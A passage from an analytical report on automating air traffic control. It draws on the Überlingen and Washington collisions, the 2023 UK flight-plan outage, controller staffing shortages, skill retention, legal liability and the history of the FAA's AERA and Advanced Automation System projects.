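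| 21:33:49 | Last moment for Zurich to order a normal descent that would put the Tupolev 1,000 feet lower before the aircraft came within 7 miles of each other | Crew are discussing the Boeing on their display | |
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | The captain tells the pilot flying to descend | |
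| 21:34:56 | | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the pilot starts down | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot starts down |
| 21:35:00 | An alarm sounds in Zurich and nobody notices it | | |
| 21:35:03 | Zurich repeats the order to descend, then describes the Boeing as on the right | Crew acknowledge and look for the Boeing, which is on their left | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | The controller does not take in the Boeing's report | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" |
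| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. A copilot on the Tupolev who had no assigned duties had twice pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The first time, the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Either the controller's order or the two advisories would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same one. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the advisories would have separated them safely. The controller's order was late, but the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet before the collision and would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev followed the order, which depended on the Boeing staying level, while the Boeing followed its advisory, which depended on the Tupolev climbing.

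The rules at the time make the Tupolev crew's choice easier to understand. ICAO's guidance warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but its procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's manual prohibited opposite manoeuvres in one paragraph and described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions in another. The BFU therefore listed the contradictory rules among the causes, alongside the late order, the descent against the TCAS advisory and the night staffing.

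### What changed, and who should have the last word

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller said. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, and pilots must now obey the advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The BFU, as quoted by FlightGlobal, had explained that the design of TCAS allows "only one procedure" after an advisory, which is to follow it. If one crew doesn't, the other crew's correct response can become dangerous.

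Before the accident, engineers had developed a change to TCAS that would have reversed its instruction to the Boeing and told it to climb when the Tupolev kept descending. According to the EUROCONTROL analysis, this would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had responded. European rules have required a later version of TCAS with better reversals on airliners since December 2015.

The priority rule works partly because TCAS has a narrow function. It acts only in the last seconds before a possible collision, coordinates both aircraft, and gives its instructions through the cockpit loudspeakers, so the crew know where they come from. Ground software that sends clearances under a controller's supervision would have none of these advantages. A crew might receive a text instruction to descend just as the supervisor radios them to climb. Both instructions come from air traffic control,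 and the TCAS rule doesn't cover which to follow.

If the supervisor's voice instructions had priority, the software would have to detect them at once. Otherwise it might send the second aircraft a clearance based on a descent that the first has abandoned. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their TCAS descent, mainly because the copilot was away from his seat and the frequency was busy, and the controller missed the report anyway. The BFU recommended that TCAS send its advisories to controllers automatically. A human-on-the-loop design would need the same kind of link in both directions. In NASA's 2010 simulation, a controller and the backup program sometimes "fought", which suggests that coordinating the two is difficult even when everything is working.

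The Überlingen collision also supports the case for automating quiet night traffic. Two aircraft were flying level on crossing courses, and traffic was so light that the second controller had gone to rest. A program could have detected the conflict several minutes ahead, and a ringing telephone would not have interrupted it. Such traffic is close to the "basic traffic" that Maastricht wants ARGOS to handle.

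The centre already had a program that detected conflicts, but the maintenance work had cut its connection to the controller's screen. The BFU estimates that the missing visual warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A separation program on the same connection might have calculated the right clearance but been unable to send it. The program's safety case would have to cover maintenance nights as well as normal ones, and include an alarm to warn staff when the connection is lost. The BFU recommended such an indication for the conflict alert.

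### Washington, 29 January 2025

At Reagan National Airport, a controller had a working conflict alert and responded to it within seconds, but an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342 still collided, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac at night while the flight, a regional jet, circled to land on runway 33.

One controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, which the tower's procedures allowed. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter's crew about the jet, then 6.5 miles away. The instructor pilot answered that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. Under visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft takes over responsibility for avoiding it, and the FAA sets no minimum distance. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had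 probably mistaken another light for the jet. Several airliners were lined up in the dark beyond the jet, and poor radio reception had cut the word "circling" from the controller's message.

In the next two minutes, the controller's traffic rose to 12 aircraft. The last seconds went as follows:

- 26 seconds before the collision, the tower's conflict alert began. An alarm sounded, "CA" flashed beside both aircraft on the radar display, and the pair appeared in a list of conflicts.
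- At 20 seconds, the controller asked the helicopter whether it had the jet in sight. At about the same time, TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory. The aircraft were about a mile apart.
- At 17 seconds, he told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind".
- At 15 seconds, the instructor again said he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller approved it and turned to another airliner.

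The controller responded about six seconds after the alert began, part of which he spent finishing an exchange with another helicopter. This was reasonably fast, but he asked a question instead of issuing the safety alert that FAA rules call for in this situation. A safety alert tells the pilot where the other aircraft is and suggests an immediate turn, climb or descent. The NTSB concluded that either crew could have avoided the collision if they had received one. It also noted that asking a question takes less mental effort than composing a safety alert, and the controller was overloaded.

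The controller formally had an approval step, but he had little basis for a decision because he couldn't see what the pilot was looking at. The alert indicated that the aircraft were converging, but the pilot said everything was under control, and the controller accepted the pilot's word. Controllers will often face the same problem when a machine's warning conflicts with what a confident person tells them, particularly if the machine has been wrong many times before.

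The tower also had an operations supervisor, whose job was to watch. He had been in that position for more than two hours and did not remember the alert, although he saw the collision. The NTSB judged that his time on duty had probably made him less alert. It cited an experiment in which expert tower controllers' average time to detect an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds, depending on the event. The supervisor of the head-on pair had 40 seconds to notice and decide. The operations supervisor was watching people rather than software, and had other duties, but his case suggests that assigning a second person to watch may not provide a second check.

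The NTSB put the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, not the controller's actions, first among the causes. A helicopter flying along the river's eastern bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33, and this helicopter was above 200 feet. The NTSB also blamed the system's reliance on visual separation and the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings.

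### Why the alarms were so easy to discount

Controllers at the tower described conflict alerts as common. In the half hour before the collision, the alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. The NTSB cites research on 607 alerts at 22 US facilities, which estimated that 81–87% were nuisance alerts. When controllers did act on a conflict, they had usually done so before the alert went off.

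Three separate calculations can trigger the alert. One covers aircraft on converging straight paths, another covers manoeuvring aircraft, and the third covers aircraft that are simply close together. The controller gets the same sound and flashing letters for all three, so the alert for a collision 26 seconds away is the same as the alert for two helicopters passing safely. The NTSB wants the FAA to make the alert reflect how severe the conflict is, and to train controllers on the improved version. An FAA manager testified that available software could use different colours or sounds.

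The alert program's present nuisance rate is too high for it to send the avoiding instruction itself. It would issue several unnecessary turns for each useful one, to aircraft at a few hundred feet, and some of those turns would create new conflicts. A program needs a much lower rate of false alarms to act alone than to alert a controller.

The designers of TCAS, the cockpit collision-avoidance system, had considered this trade-off. On descent, TCAS gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground, because early equipment reacted to aircraft waiting on the runway. The jet was at about 450 feet when it received its traffic advisory, and pilots are trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit.

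In the NTSB's simulations of this accident, ACAS X would have warned the jet's crew 8 seconds earlier but would not have told them how to avoid the collision, because it has the same altitude limit for such advisories as the existing system. When the simulations allowed advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. That result comes from one set of circumstances, and the same change might cause unwanted climbs at other airports, so the NTSB asks the FAA to study lower limits before requiring them. It also recommends ACAS X for new and existing airliners, and the helicopter version for helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard for that version is finished.

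A simpler aid is ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilots. In another simulation, it would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, each time giving the helicopter's direction and distance. The NTSB wants it in every aircraft that flies where aircraft must broadcast their positions. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which contains a similar requirement, in December 2025. Both proposals would give pilots better information and leave the decision with them.

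### Close calls that never became accidents

An accident report can explain in detail how a failure happened, but it can't show how often the same chain of events begins and somebody stops it. The Washington investigation is unusual because it also collected figures on close calls before the collision. According to FAA data, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within a mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024, or roughly 15,000 times in total.

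Pilots reported very few of the 390 monthly encounters. One reporting programme received 85 accounts of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters there in almost five years, or about one and a half a month. Many of the encounters were probably legal and uneventful, with a pilot watching the other aircraft the whole time. But the FAA's reviewers classified none of the 874 automatic reports of possible risk that they reviewed from the area as a near-collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. The NTSB found that the reviews focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule.

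An accident investigation may record an error that a controller missed, but a controller who rejects a dangerous proposal or catches a pilot's misheard altitude normally files no report. Counting accidents therefore makes controllers look worse than they are, and makes replacing them look safer than it is. Accident counts also can't provide the miss rate that a safety case needs, because nobody has counted the errors that controllers caught. A log of rejected proposals, like the one lawmakers asked the FAA about for SMART, would provide part of that count.

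### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

Software outages raise the fallback problem. On a public holiday in August 2023, one unusual flight plan disabled a NATS program and its backup in less than 20 seconds. No aircraft lost separation as a result, but NATS had to cut traffic sharply, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. NATS's incident report and an independent review for the CAA describe the outage.

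The program receives flight plans from EUROCONTROL and converts them into a form that the UK's control system can use. It also extracts the section of each route that lies in UK airspace. At 8:32 a.m. it received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan contained the airline's original route and a longer version to which EUROCONTROL had added intermediate points.

The program used the longer version to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace, then looked for the same points in the original route. The exit point wasn't there, which the rules allow, so the program looked for the next point after it. That point was "DVL", the code for Deauville in northern France. But Devils Lake in North Dakota has the same code, and the flight would pass it hours before reaching the UK. The program matched Devils Lake instead, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace before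 entering it.

The program had no instructions for this situation. Its designers had decided that it should stop rather than pass doubtful data to controllers, so it shut itself down. The backup took over, received the same plan, applied the same logic and also shut down.

Controllers could carry on normally at first because their system held about four hours of flight data. Staff began entering new plans by hand but could manage only about 60 an hour, at most a fifth of what the program handled. NATS therefore restricted the number of flights before the stored data ran out. The engineer needed on site took about an hour and a half to arrive, and more than four hours passed before NATS asked the program's manufacturer for help. The program was working again at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions shortly after 18:00. By then airlines had aircraft and crews in the wrong places, and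 the delays lasted for days.

The program was conventional, rule-based software, so avoiding AI would not have prevented the failure. Ordinary operating experience would not have revealed the fault either. The program had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018. By the rule of three, that record supports 95% confidence only that fewer than one plan in 5 million will stop the program. At about 3 million plans a year, it could still have failed every 20 months. The backup protected only against broken hardware, because two copies of a program make the same mistake when they receive the same input. Erzberger wanted TSAFE to share no code with his main program for this reason.

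The shutdown was safe because the program prepared data for flights hours ahead, people were still separating the aircraft, and most of the affected flights could wait on the ground. Stopping is a safe response to doubtful data only if someone else can take over the work in time. If software for tactical control stopped in the same way, the aircraft would already be in the air and controllers would have minutes instead of four hours.

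### The US ground stop of November 2026

Three days after SMART's nationwide expansion, a ground stop held departing aircraft at airports across the US. The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause because it does not feed the air traffic control system directly. That reasoning is sound for a failure like the British one, in which a bad input passes from one program to the next and stops it. SMART could still cause trouble through the people who accept its recommendations, but a bad recommendation would be much more likely to overload a sector or delay some flights than to halt departures everywhere. The FAA's explanation is therefore plausible, although the agency chose SMART and was under pressure over its rapid expansion. Ruling out SMART does not establish what failed, whether a backup failed with it, or how much traffic staff could handle by hand. Those details made the British failure useful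 to designers, and without them the ground stop provides little evidence about any of the three designs.

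## Effects on controllers' jobs, staffing and skills

How much traffic controllers can handle by hand after an outage depends on how many controllers a provider has and how well they have kept in practice. Automation could relieve a shortage of controllers that already delays flights, but a provider that uses it to employ fewer controllers, or to turn controllers into supervisors, will be able to handle less traffic by hand when the automation fails.

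### How large the shortage is

The US figures in the table come from the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* and from GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), an audit for the Senate. The number of European controllers comes from EUROCONTROL's *High-level Summary Report on Preliminary ACE 2024 Data* (2025). The other European figures come from *ATCO Shortage* by Baumgartner, who works on European research and regulation for IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations.

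| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified controllers | About 11,000 in April 2026 | 17,584 in 2024, at 38 providers |
| Shortfall | About 1,600 below the FAA's target | 700 to 800 in the core area |
| Time to qualify | 2 to 6 years from application to full certification | 30 to 43 months of training on average |
| Losses on the way | 43% of those who started at the academy in 2017–2022 had left by 2024 | About 400 candidates enter selection for each one who succeeds |

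The US controller shortfall more than halved in 2026, mostly because the FAA lowered its staffing target. In February, *US watchdog to review high failure rate* (Shepardson, 2026) put the shortfall at about 3,500, with many controllers working six-day weeks. In May, the FAA cut its target from 14,633 certified controllers to 12,563 (AIN, 2026). AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* linked the cut partly to AI and automated scheduling, but the FAA's plan contains a simpler explanation. The FAA multiplies the staff it needs by a factor that allows for leave, training and other time away from traffic, and it reduced that factor from 2.14 to 1.87. If the target scales with the factor, this change alone lowers the target to about 12,800 and accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the cut. The new target is therefore not evidence that AI can do the work of 2,000 controllers.

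Hiring closes the staffing gap slowly. The FAA plans to hire 6,900 trainees over three years, but it expects to lose about 5,300 people in the same period and gain only 620 certified controllers, which would still leave it 1,250 short of the lower target. The academy is the largest source of losses, and AVweb's *Inspector General to Audit FAA Air Traffic Controller Training* reported a failure rate there of more than 30% in fiscal year 2024.

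In Europe, traffic grew by 5.5% in 2024 and the number of operational controllers by 1.4%. EUROCONTROL estimates that flow management delays cost airspace users €3.9 billion that year, more than providers spent on employing those controllers. AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* describes an analysis in which the airlines' association IATA attributes most of the delays to a small group of providers, particularly in France and Germany. Europe has since reduced delays without any software that separates airliners by itself. EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report April 2026* (2026) shows total delay 31% lower than a year earlier, and delay due to short staffing 39% lower.

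### How many people each design could save

Suppose a control centre has 40 controllers working in its busiest hour, two for each of 20 open sectors. The table shows how far each design might reduce the number of controllers if traffic stays the same.

| Arrangement | Controllers at the screens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers per sector | 40 | Normal European practice |
| The same, with an advisory tool that lets each sector take 15% more traffic | 36 | Assumed gain |
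| One controller per sector, at up to 80% of capacity | 25 | One simulator experiment with seven controllers |
| One supervisor for three to five of today's sectors | 4 to 7 | Projection by Erzberger |
| Full autonomy | 0 | No evidence |

In this example, having controllers work alone would save 15 of the 40 staff, rather than half. DLR tested solo working only up to 80% of a sector's capacity, so the centre would need 25 smaller sectors to carry the same traffic, and the extra boundaries would require more coordination between sectors. For supervision, the closest thing to a measurement is NASA's 2012 simulation, in which each controller supervised twice the normal traffic for 40 minutes at a time, considerably less than one person covering five sectors.

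These numbers also exclude the staff needed to take over in an outage. A provider can safely count a position as saved only if it would not need that person then, and if tactical control is automated, there may be very few such positions.

Even if AI allowed providers to employ fewer controllers, total costs would fall by a smaller proportion than controller numbers. Operational controllers account for a third of European providers' costs, and providers employ an average of 2.1 other staff for each one. Removing 15 of every 40 controllers would cut total costs by about an eighth, before paying for the software. Shorter delays would probably be worth more to airlines than lower charges.

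Starting automation in quiet traffic, as Maastricht intends, saves even less controller time. If the centre in the example uses 600 controller-hours a day, but only six people work between one and three in the morning, automating those two hours frees 12 controller-hours, or 2% of the total. Maastricht is not planning for a smaller workforce. EUROCONTROL (2026) reported that staffing there was stable and that it planned to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years. In the same announcement, it named automation as part of the centre's future.

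The largest saving in the FAA's plan comes from scheduling. The average US controller handles traffic for 4.0 hours of an eight-hour shift, down from 4.7 in 2008, and managers still draw up rosters by hand. The FAA calculates that better scheduling tools could raise the average to five hours, which would meet its staffing target without more hiring. This projection is doubtful for individual facilities, because an hour gained at a well-staffed tower does not relieve the shortage at the New York approach centre, which had 112 certified controllers in September 2025 against a target of 160. A fifth hour of handling traffic may also tire controllers. But scheduling software doesn't direct aircraft, so it needs a much less demanding safety case than a conflict resolver.

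### Does the shortage make more automation necessary?

US flights rose by about 10% between 2015 and 2024, according to GAO, while the controller workforce in 2025 was 6% smaller than in 2015. The usual ways to cover a controller shortage are nearly exhausted. Overtime made up 7.3% of US controllers' hours in 2025, up from 1.7% in 2013, and the FAA calls this level unreasonable. Switzerland decided to raise controllers' retirement age from 56 to 60, but Baumgartner cites a study, partly funded by Swiss controllers and their employer, that found a measurable mental decline with age.

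Hiring more controllers would not solve the problem indefinitely either. Providers have created capacity by splitting sectors until one team can cope with the traffic in each, and Baumgartner thinks this cannot continue. An airliner flying 8 miles a minute crosses a 120-mile sector in 15 minutes. If the provider cuts the sector in half, the airliner needs an extra handoff and each team has only seven and a half minutes to plan for it. Eventually the extra coordination uses up the capacity that the split was meant to create. Providers can then add capacity only by giving teams tools that let them handle more aircraft or by organising the airspace differently.

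EUROCONTROL has advised providers to recruit more controllers and speed up digitalisation, according to Airline Economics. Brazil is sometimes treated as a model for digitalisation. *Air Navigation System Characterisation* reports that traffic there grew in 2025 while the number of operational controllers rose only from 3,890 to 3,893, and attributes this to modernisation. One year of figures can't show whether modernisation was the reason or controllers already had time to spare.

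The FAA's plan suggests that controller numbers are only part of the problem. Compared with 2000, the US has 3% fewer controllers and trainees but 16% less traffic, so each handles fewer flights on average. Training is also cheap relative to the delays. Baumgartner puts the cost of a new controller at €600,000, or €420–480 million for the 700 to 800 missing in core Europe. (He gives a total of €50–200 million, which does not fit his own unit cost.) Even the higher total is a one-off cost, while he puts the cost of the shortage to airlines at €800 million a year. He and CANSO's *New EU report highlights need for greater investment* agree that Europe's cost-efficiency targets are part of the problem, a complaint made more credible by the fact that employers and controllers rarely share one.

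Timing also weakens the case for automation. A trainee hired today should be certified within a few years, but there is no approval route for software that separates airliners unsupervised. New tools also take up controllers' time before they save any. Five days of training for each of 11,000 controllers takes 55,000 shifts, about as many as 250 people work in a year.

The shortage therefore seems to justify buying tools that are available now, such as conflict detection, simulators and scheduling software. It is a poor reason to remove the approval step from tactical control, because a short-staffed provider is least able to take over from the automation.

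### What controllers say they would accept

A professor of social informatics at the University of Warwick watched UK controllers at work and interviewed them for Project Bluebird. The controllers were cautiously optimistic. One liked the idea that an AI could consider a flight's whole path across the network, while a tactical controller sees one sector. Others worried about "black boxes", and one would accept an AI's suggestions only "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". The account published by Stuff doesn't say how many controllers were interviewed, so it's unclear how common these views are.

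One controller remembered colleagues being nervous when conflict alerts were introduced, then learning to trust them and to recognise the few situations in which they were wrong. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it only works if controllers see errors fairly often. If dangerous proposals were as rare as in the earlier example, controllers would come to trust the system anyway, because nearly every proposal would be good.

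These opinions concern AI that recommends clearances, and NATS has committed to keeping humans in the loop for the foreseeable future. There is less evidence on whether controllers would accept a supervisory role. The five people who controlled sectors in NASA's 2012 simulation liked it, but their jobs did not depend on their answers. Nor did the jobs of the seven controllers in DLR's experiment, who went back to working in pairs afterwards. Controllers may answer differently if their employer proposes to close half the positions.

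### The unions

Controllers at the FAA belong to the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). Its president, Nick Daniels, said in *Written Testimony of Nick Daniels* (2025) that it represents nearly 20,000 workers, including traffic management staff as well as controllers. NATCA's representation of traffic management staff matters to the dispute over SMART, which is a traffic management tool. NATCA told FLYING that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of the system. Daleo reported that major airlines had been involved and largely supported SMART.

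NATCA had engaged with modernisation. NATCA (2025) described Daniels's testimony on the union's position on new technology, infrastructure and staffing, and the union and the FAA had developed a staffing model together in 2015. In May 2026 the FAA lowered its staffing target without the union's involvement, and by September the union had been excluded twice in four months. Daleo reported in *ATCs Left Out of FAA Staffing Model Change, Union Says* that NATCA disputes the new model and thinks it rests on faulty research that helped cause the shortage.

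The FAA's *SMART One Pager* states that controllers remain responsible for separation and that SMART "helps them do that". This is a reasonable answer to fears that SMART will replace controllers, but it does not explain why the airlines took part in the work and the union did not. Controllers' workload depends directly on how much traffic the planners send them, even if, as the FAA could argue, a planning tool leaves their duties unchanged.

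A higher staffing target means more members for NATCA, and a lower one makes the FAA's shortage look smaller. This is a reason to be wary of either side's number, but it hardly affects the case for consulting controllers about the systems they use. Controllers know which of a system's recommendations will fail in practice, and their reports of bad ones would give the FAA inexpensive safety data.

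IFATCA is open to some automation. Baumgartner calls for a fundamental overhaul of traffic management "with the assistance of new technology", though he also wants more training places and warns against lowering quality to fill positions. IFATCA's European branch reports that the federation has joined two new SESAR research consortia, with work due to start in September 2026, and continues to treat fatigue as a safety issue.

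Any European provider that wanted to change how it staffs a sector would have to negotiate with its own unions. ATCEUC's *Final Communique* (2026) describes a coordinating body of 34 autonomous unions with more than 14,000 members, including controllers and technical staff. The FAA can negotiate single-controller working once for the whole country, but in Europe the same change would require many separate negotiations, and an agreement covering one centre might not bind a neighbouring one.

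### Whether supervisors would keep their skills

There is little direct evidence from controllers for Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use, because hardly any of them have spent months supervising software that separates aircraft. The closest case is Maastricht during the pandemic, but controllers there still handled the little traffic that remained.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than controllers have. In 2014 Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying without automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step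 and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

Sixteen pilots kept their hand-flying skills but declined at mental tasks, which is a concern for supervising controllers because their work is almost entirely mental. Because the pilots were tested only once, the results can't show how quickly the skills fade. The decline was linked with wandering attention, which does not prove that inattention caused it but does suggest that a supervisor who follows the traffic actively may lose less skill than one who waits for an alarm.

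After the academy, new US controllers train on real traffic with an experienced controller beside them. If software takes the simple flights, as it would under both Maastricht's plan and flight-based automation, trainees would lose the traffic that beginners can safely handle. They would have to start with difficult flights or learn to handle the simple ones in a simulator.

### What regular practice would cost

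One remedy is to rotate controllers between supervised and manual sectors. If a centre has 30 sectors and one supervisor can cover three, ten people are enough. If everyone must spend a quarter of their working time controlling by hand, the centre needs 12. Nine supervise 27 sectors, and three control the others. That is two extra controllers, but still far fewer than the 30 needed to run every sector by hand with one controller each. This arrangement requires manual sectors that one person can manage. If automation has doubled the traffic, the provider would have to split those sectors or keep some of them less busy. Even with regular practice, 12 controllers could not run all 30 sectors by hand during an outage.

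Controllers who supervise software need to stay skilled at handling the situations in which it is likely to fail, such as storms, crossing climbs and descents, and uncomfortably heavy traffic. Practising during quiet hours doesn't maintain those skills because the traffic is too easy, and providers can't deliberately create harder conditions with passengers on board.

Simulators can give controllers practice at working without the AI, including when it fails without warning in the middle of a busy session. Four simulator days a year for each of 11,000 US controllers would take 44,000 shifts. At 220 shifts per person per year, that is the work of 200 people, or an eighth of the present shortfall, before counting instructors and the staff who play pilots. The FAA already calls training capacity the main constraint on workforce growth, so refresher sessions would compete with new trainees for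 the same rooms and instructors.

Licensing rules would need to change as well. A European controller must complete a minimum number of hours to keep a qualification for a particular unit, and can't simply resume work there after more than 90 days without using it. These rules date from a time when controllers working a sector directed the traffic themselves. If hours spent supervising software count in full, a controller could stay qualified for years without issuing a clearance. A better rule would count manual hours separately and test controllers on taking over from the software, including when it gives no sign that it has failed.

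### Who is responsible for a mistake

When a controller approves a bad proposal, the clearance is legally the controller's own. Whether the controller was negligent then depends largely on what a careful colleague would have noticed. If the software proposes sending an airliner down to 34,000 feet and the display shows another aircraft there, the controller should have refused. But if the display shows the other aircraft in the wrong place, it is hard to see what the controller did wrong.

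Controllers who are at fault in a crash usually do not pay the damages themselves. US controllers are federal employees, so victims' families sue the government, and elsewhere the employer usually pays. In many countries, however, a prosecutor can still charge a controller with a crime. European rules on incident reporting protect staff who make honest mistakes consistent with their training, but not those who are grossly negligent, and they do not override national criminal law.

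Courts can also hold people other than the controller responsible. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the service provider in 2007 and acquitted four other employees. The same reasoning could apply to a manager who gave controllers more proposals than anyone could check. The provider could argue that the controller had approved the proposal, but this defence would be weak if its own records showed that controllers approved everything within two seconds.

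Failing to stop a bad clearance is an omission, and the law generally punishes an omission only if the person had a duty to act and a fair chance to do so. Forty seconds may not be a fair chance, particularly for a supervisor who was watching a different pair of aircraft. No court appears to have decided a case like this. Until one does, the supervisor's responsibility would depend heavily on the provider's written procedures. Those procedures could follow NASA's 2012 simulation, in which controllers were not accountable for conflicts that the software had failed to detect or report.

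A stricter rule might make the traffic less safe. Supervisors who expect blame for every error will override the software whenever they feel uneasy, and the 2010 simulation showed how a controller's clearance can conflict with an automatic one. But a lenient rule leaves nobody in the control room answerable for the errors that matter most, so the provider and the manufacturer must be answerable instead. EU law is moving in that direction. A new directive on defective products treats software as a product and lets an injured passenger claim against its maker without proving that anyone was negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

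## Deployment dates: what was planned and what arrived

In the 1980s, the FAA expected software to be separating airliners across the US by 2000. If that plan had worked, courts would have had to decide about 25 years ago who is responsible for a clearance issued by a computer. Engineers and governments have kept setting dates for automated control since then, and the accuracy of their past forecasts is probably the best guide to how far to trust the present ones.

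### AERA and its promises

The plan was called AERA, for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control. The FAA's *The AERA Concept* (1981) describes a computer that projects each flight 10 to 30 minutes ahead, finds conflicts, chooses solutions that keep aircraft close to their requested routes, and sends the clearances by data link or synthetic voice. The controller is "the manager of AERA" and can step in at any point, so the plan was human-on-the-loop control for most en route traffic.

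Automation was attractive because it could save fuel. The preferred cruising altitude for flights from New York to Washington was 24,000 to 26,000 feet, but fixed procedures had kept them at 16,000 to 17,000, where they burned 7 to 8% more fuel. The FAA calculated that letting the streams of traffic mix on one restricted route in the Northeast would produce a conflict only 1% of the time. A computer that could handle those conflicts would make the restriction unnecessary.

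The FAA's experts had also considered what would happen if a control centre failed. The system would use backup clearances stored at neighbouring sites to thin out the traffic automatically until controllers could manage it. The experts concluded that existing equipment was good enough and that engineers could design AERA so that no failure would endanger an aircraft.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious in *Technology and the Evolution of the ATC System* (1982). It expected engineers to need 5 to 10 years to define AERA and another 5 to 8 to install it, which would put the system in place between 1992 and 2000. It reported an early estimate that each controller might handle twice as many aircraft, but warned that controllers and airlines might not accept the system, and that people would struggle to run traffic by hand if AERA failed and had no adequate automated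 backup.

Staff cuts were central to the finances of the FAA's modernisation plan. *Improving the Air Traffic Control System*, Lewis's (1983) study for the Congressional Budget Office, examined the whole plan. It would cost $10.7 billion and cut air traffic staff from an authorised 37,122 in 1983 to 23,500 by 2000. On the FAA's assumptions, the plan would return 24.3% a year. If only half the expected savings in operating costs were achieved, the government would lose money.

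Controllers remember the project as an attack on them. IFATCA's *Back To The Future* places AERA's launch after the 1981 strike, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers, and compares the claims made for AERA with those made for AI now. The strike may well have strengthened the case for AERA, but it can't have prompted the project, because the FAA's concept is dated March 1981 and the strike began in August.

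### The Advanced Automation System

AERA needed new computers, which the Advanced Automation System was to supply along with new workstations for control centres and towers. In 1983 the FAA expected the system to cost $2.5 billion and to be complete in 1996, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1992). In *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, Nelson (2024) recalls working on both projects at MITRE, the FAA's research contractor, and quotes a 1985 plan to have the first AERA software operating in 1993 and the last two phases by 2000. The final phase would have ended the human sector controller's job.

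The FAA gave IBM the main contract in July 1988. *Advanced Automation System* (Li, 1994), GAO's testimony to Congress, reported that the estimated cost had since risen from $4.3 billion to $5.9 billion, and that an FAA task force thought $6.9 billion more likely. The new workstations were three years late and would probably slip another 20 months.

Much of the trouble came from the FAA's requirement that key parts of the system work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998), IBM tried to meet this requirement with a very complicated design, and its programmers ended up changing the equivalent of every line of the workstation software. Meanwhile, the FAA could not settle basic matters such as how to show controllers' paper strips on a screen. Li rejected the excuse that Congress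 had provided too little money or that federal purchasing rules were to blame.

In June 1994 the FAA broke up the project and relaxed the limit on downtime from three seconds a year to five minutes. One of the five segments, which connected control centres to radars and other outside systems, was already in service. The FAA kept the workstations in a simpler form, due at the first centre in October 1998, and cancelled the segment that was to carry AERA. The DOT Office of Inspector General estimated that about $1.5 billion of the $2.6 billion spent on the whole programme was lost.

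AERA never got far enough to fail, although this history is often told as a warning about automation. The FAA put AERA's cost at about $240 million, or 4% of the $5.9 billion. Nearly all the rest was for screens, networks and reliable computers, and those caused the project to fail. Nelson still thinks the cancellation was a mistake, because the benefits to airlines outweighed the cost. He says from memory that his team's 1987 risk analysis predicted a cost close to the one that shocked Congress seven years later.

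According to Li, the last two versions of AERA could provide the same benefits to airlines, because the only difference was that the final one was fully automated. The FAA might have reduced its payroll by taking that last step, but it would also have had to make the hardest safety case.

### What arrived instead

One modest part of AERA, the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), did reach controllers. It warns them of predicted conflicts and lets them try out alternatives, which keeps the human in the loop. The FAA first installed it at Indianapolis in January 1996, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1998). Nearly 11 years later, AIN's *URET Comes Online at En Route Centers* (2006) reported it running at all 20 en route centres. Nelson knew of no other AERA function in service by 2011.

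Research on the ambitious version continued for a while. *The Human Air Traffic Management Role in a Highly Automated Air Traffic System* (Klein) describes a MITRE programme that aimed at "2010 and beyond" and turned the controller into a "traffic manager".

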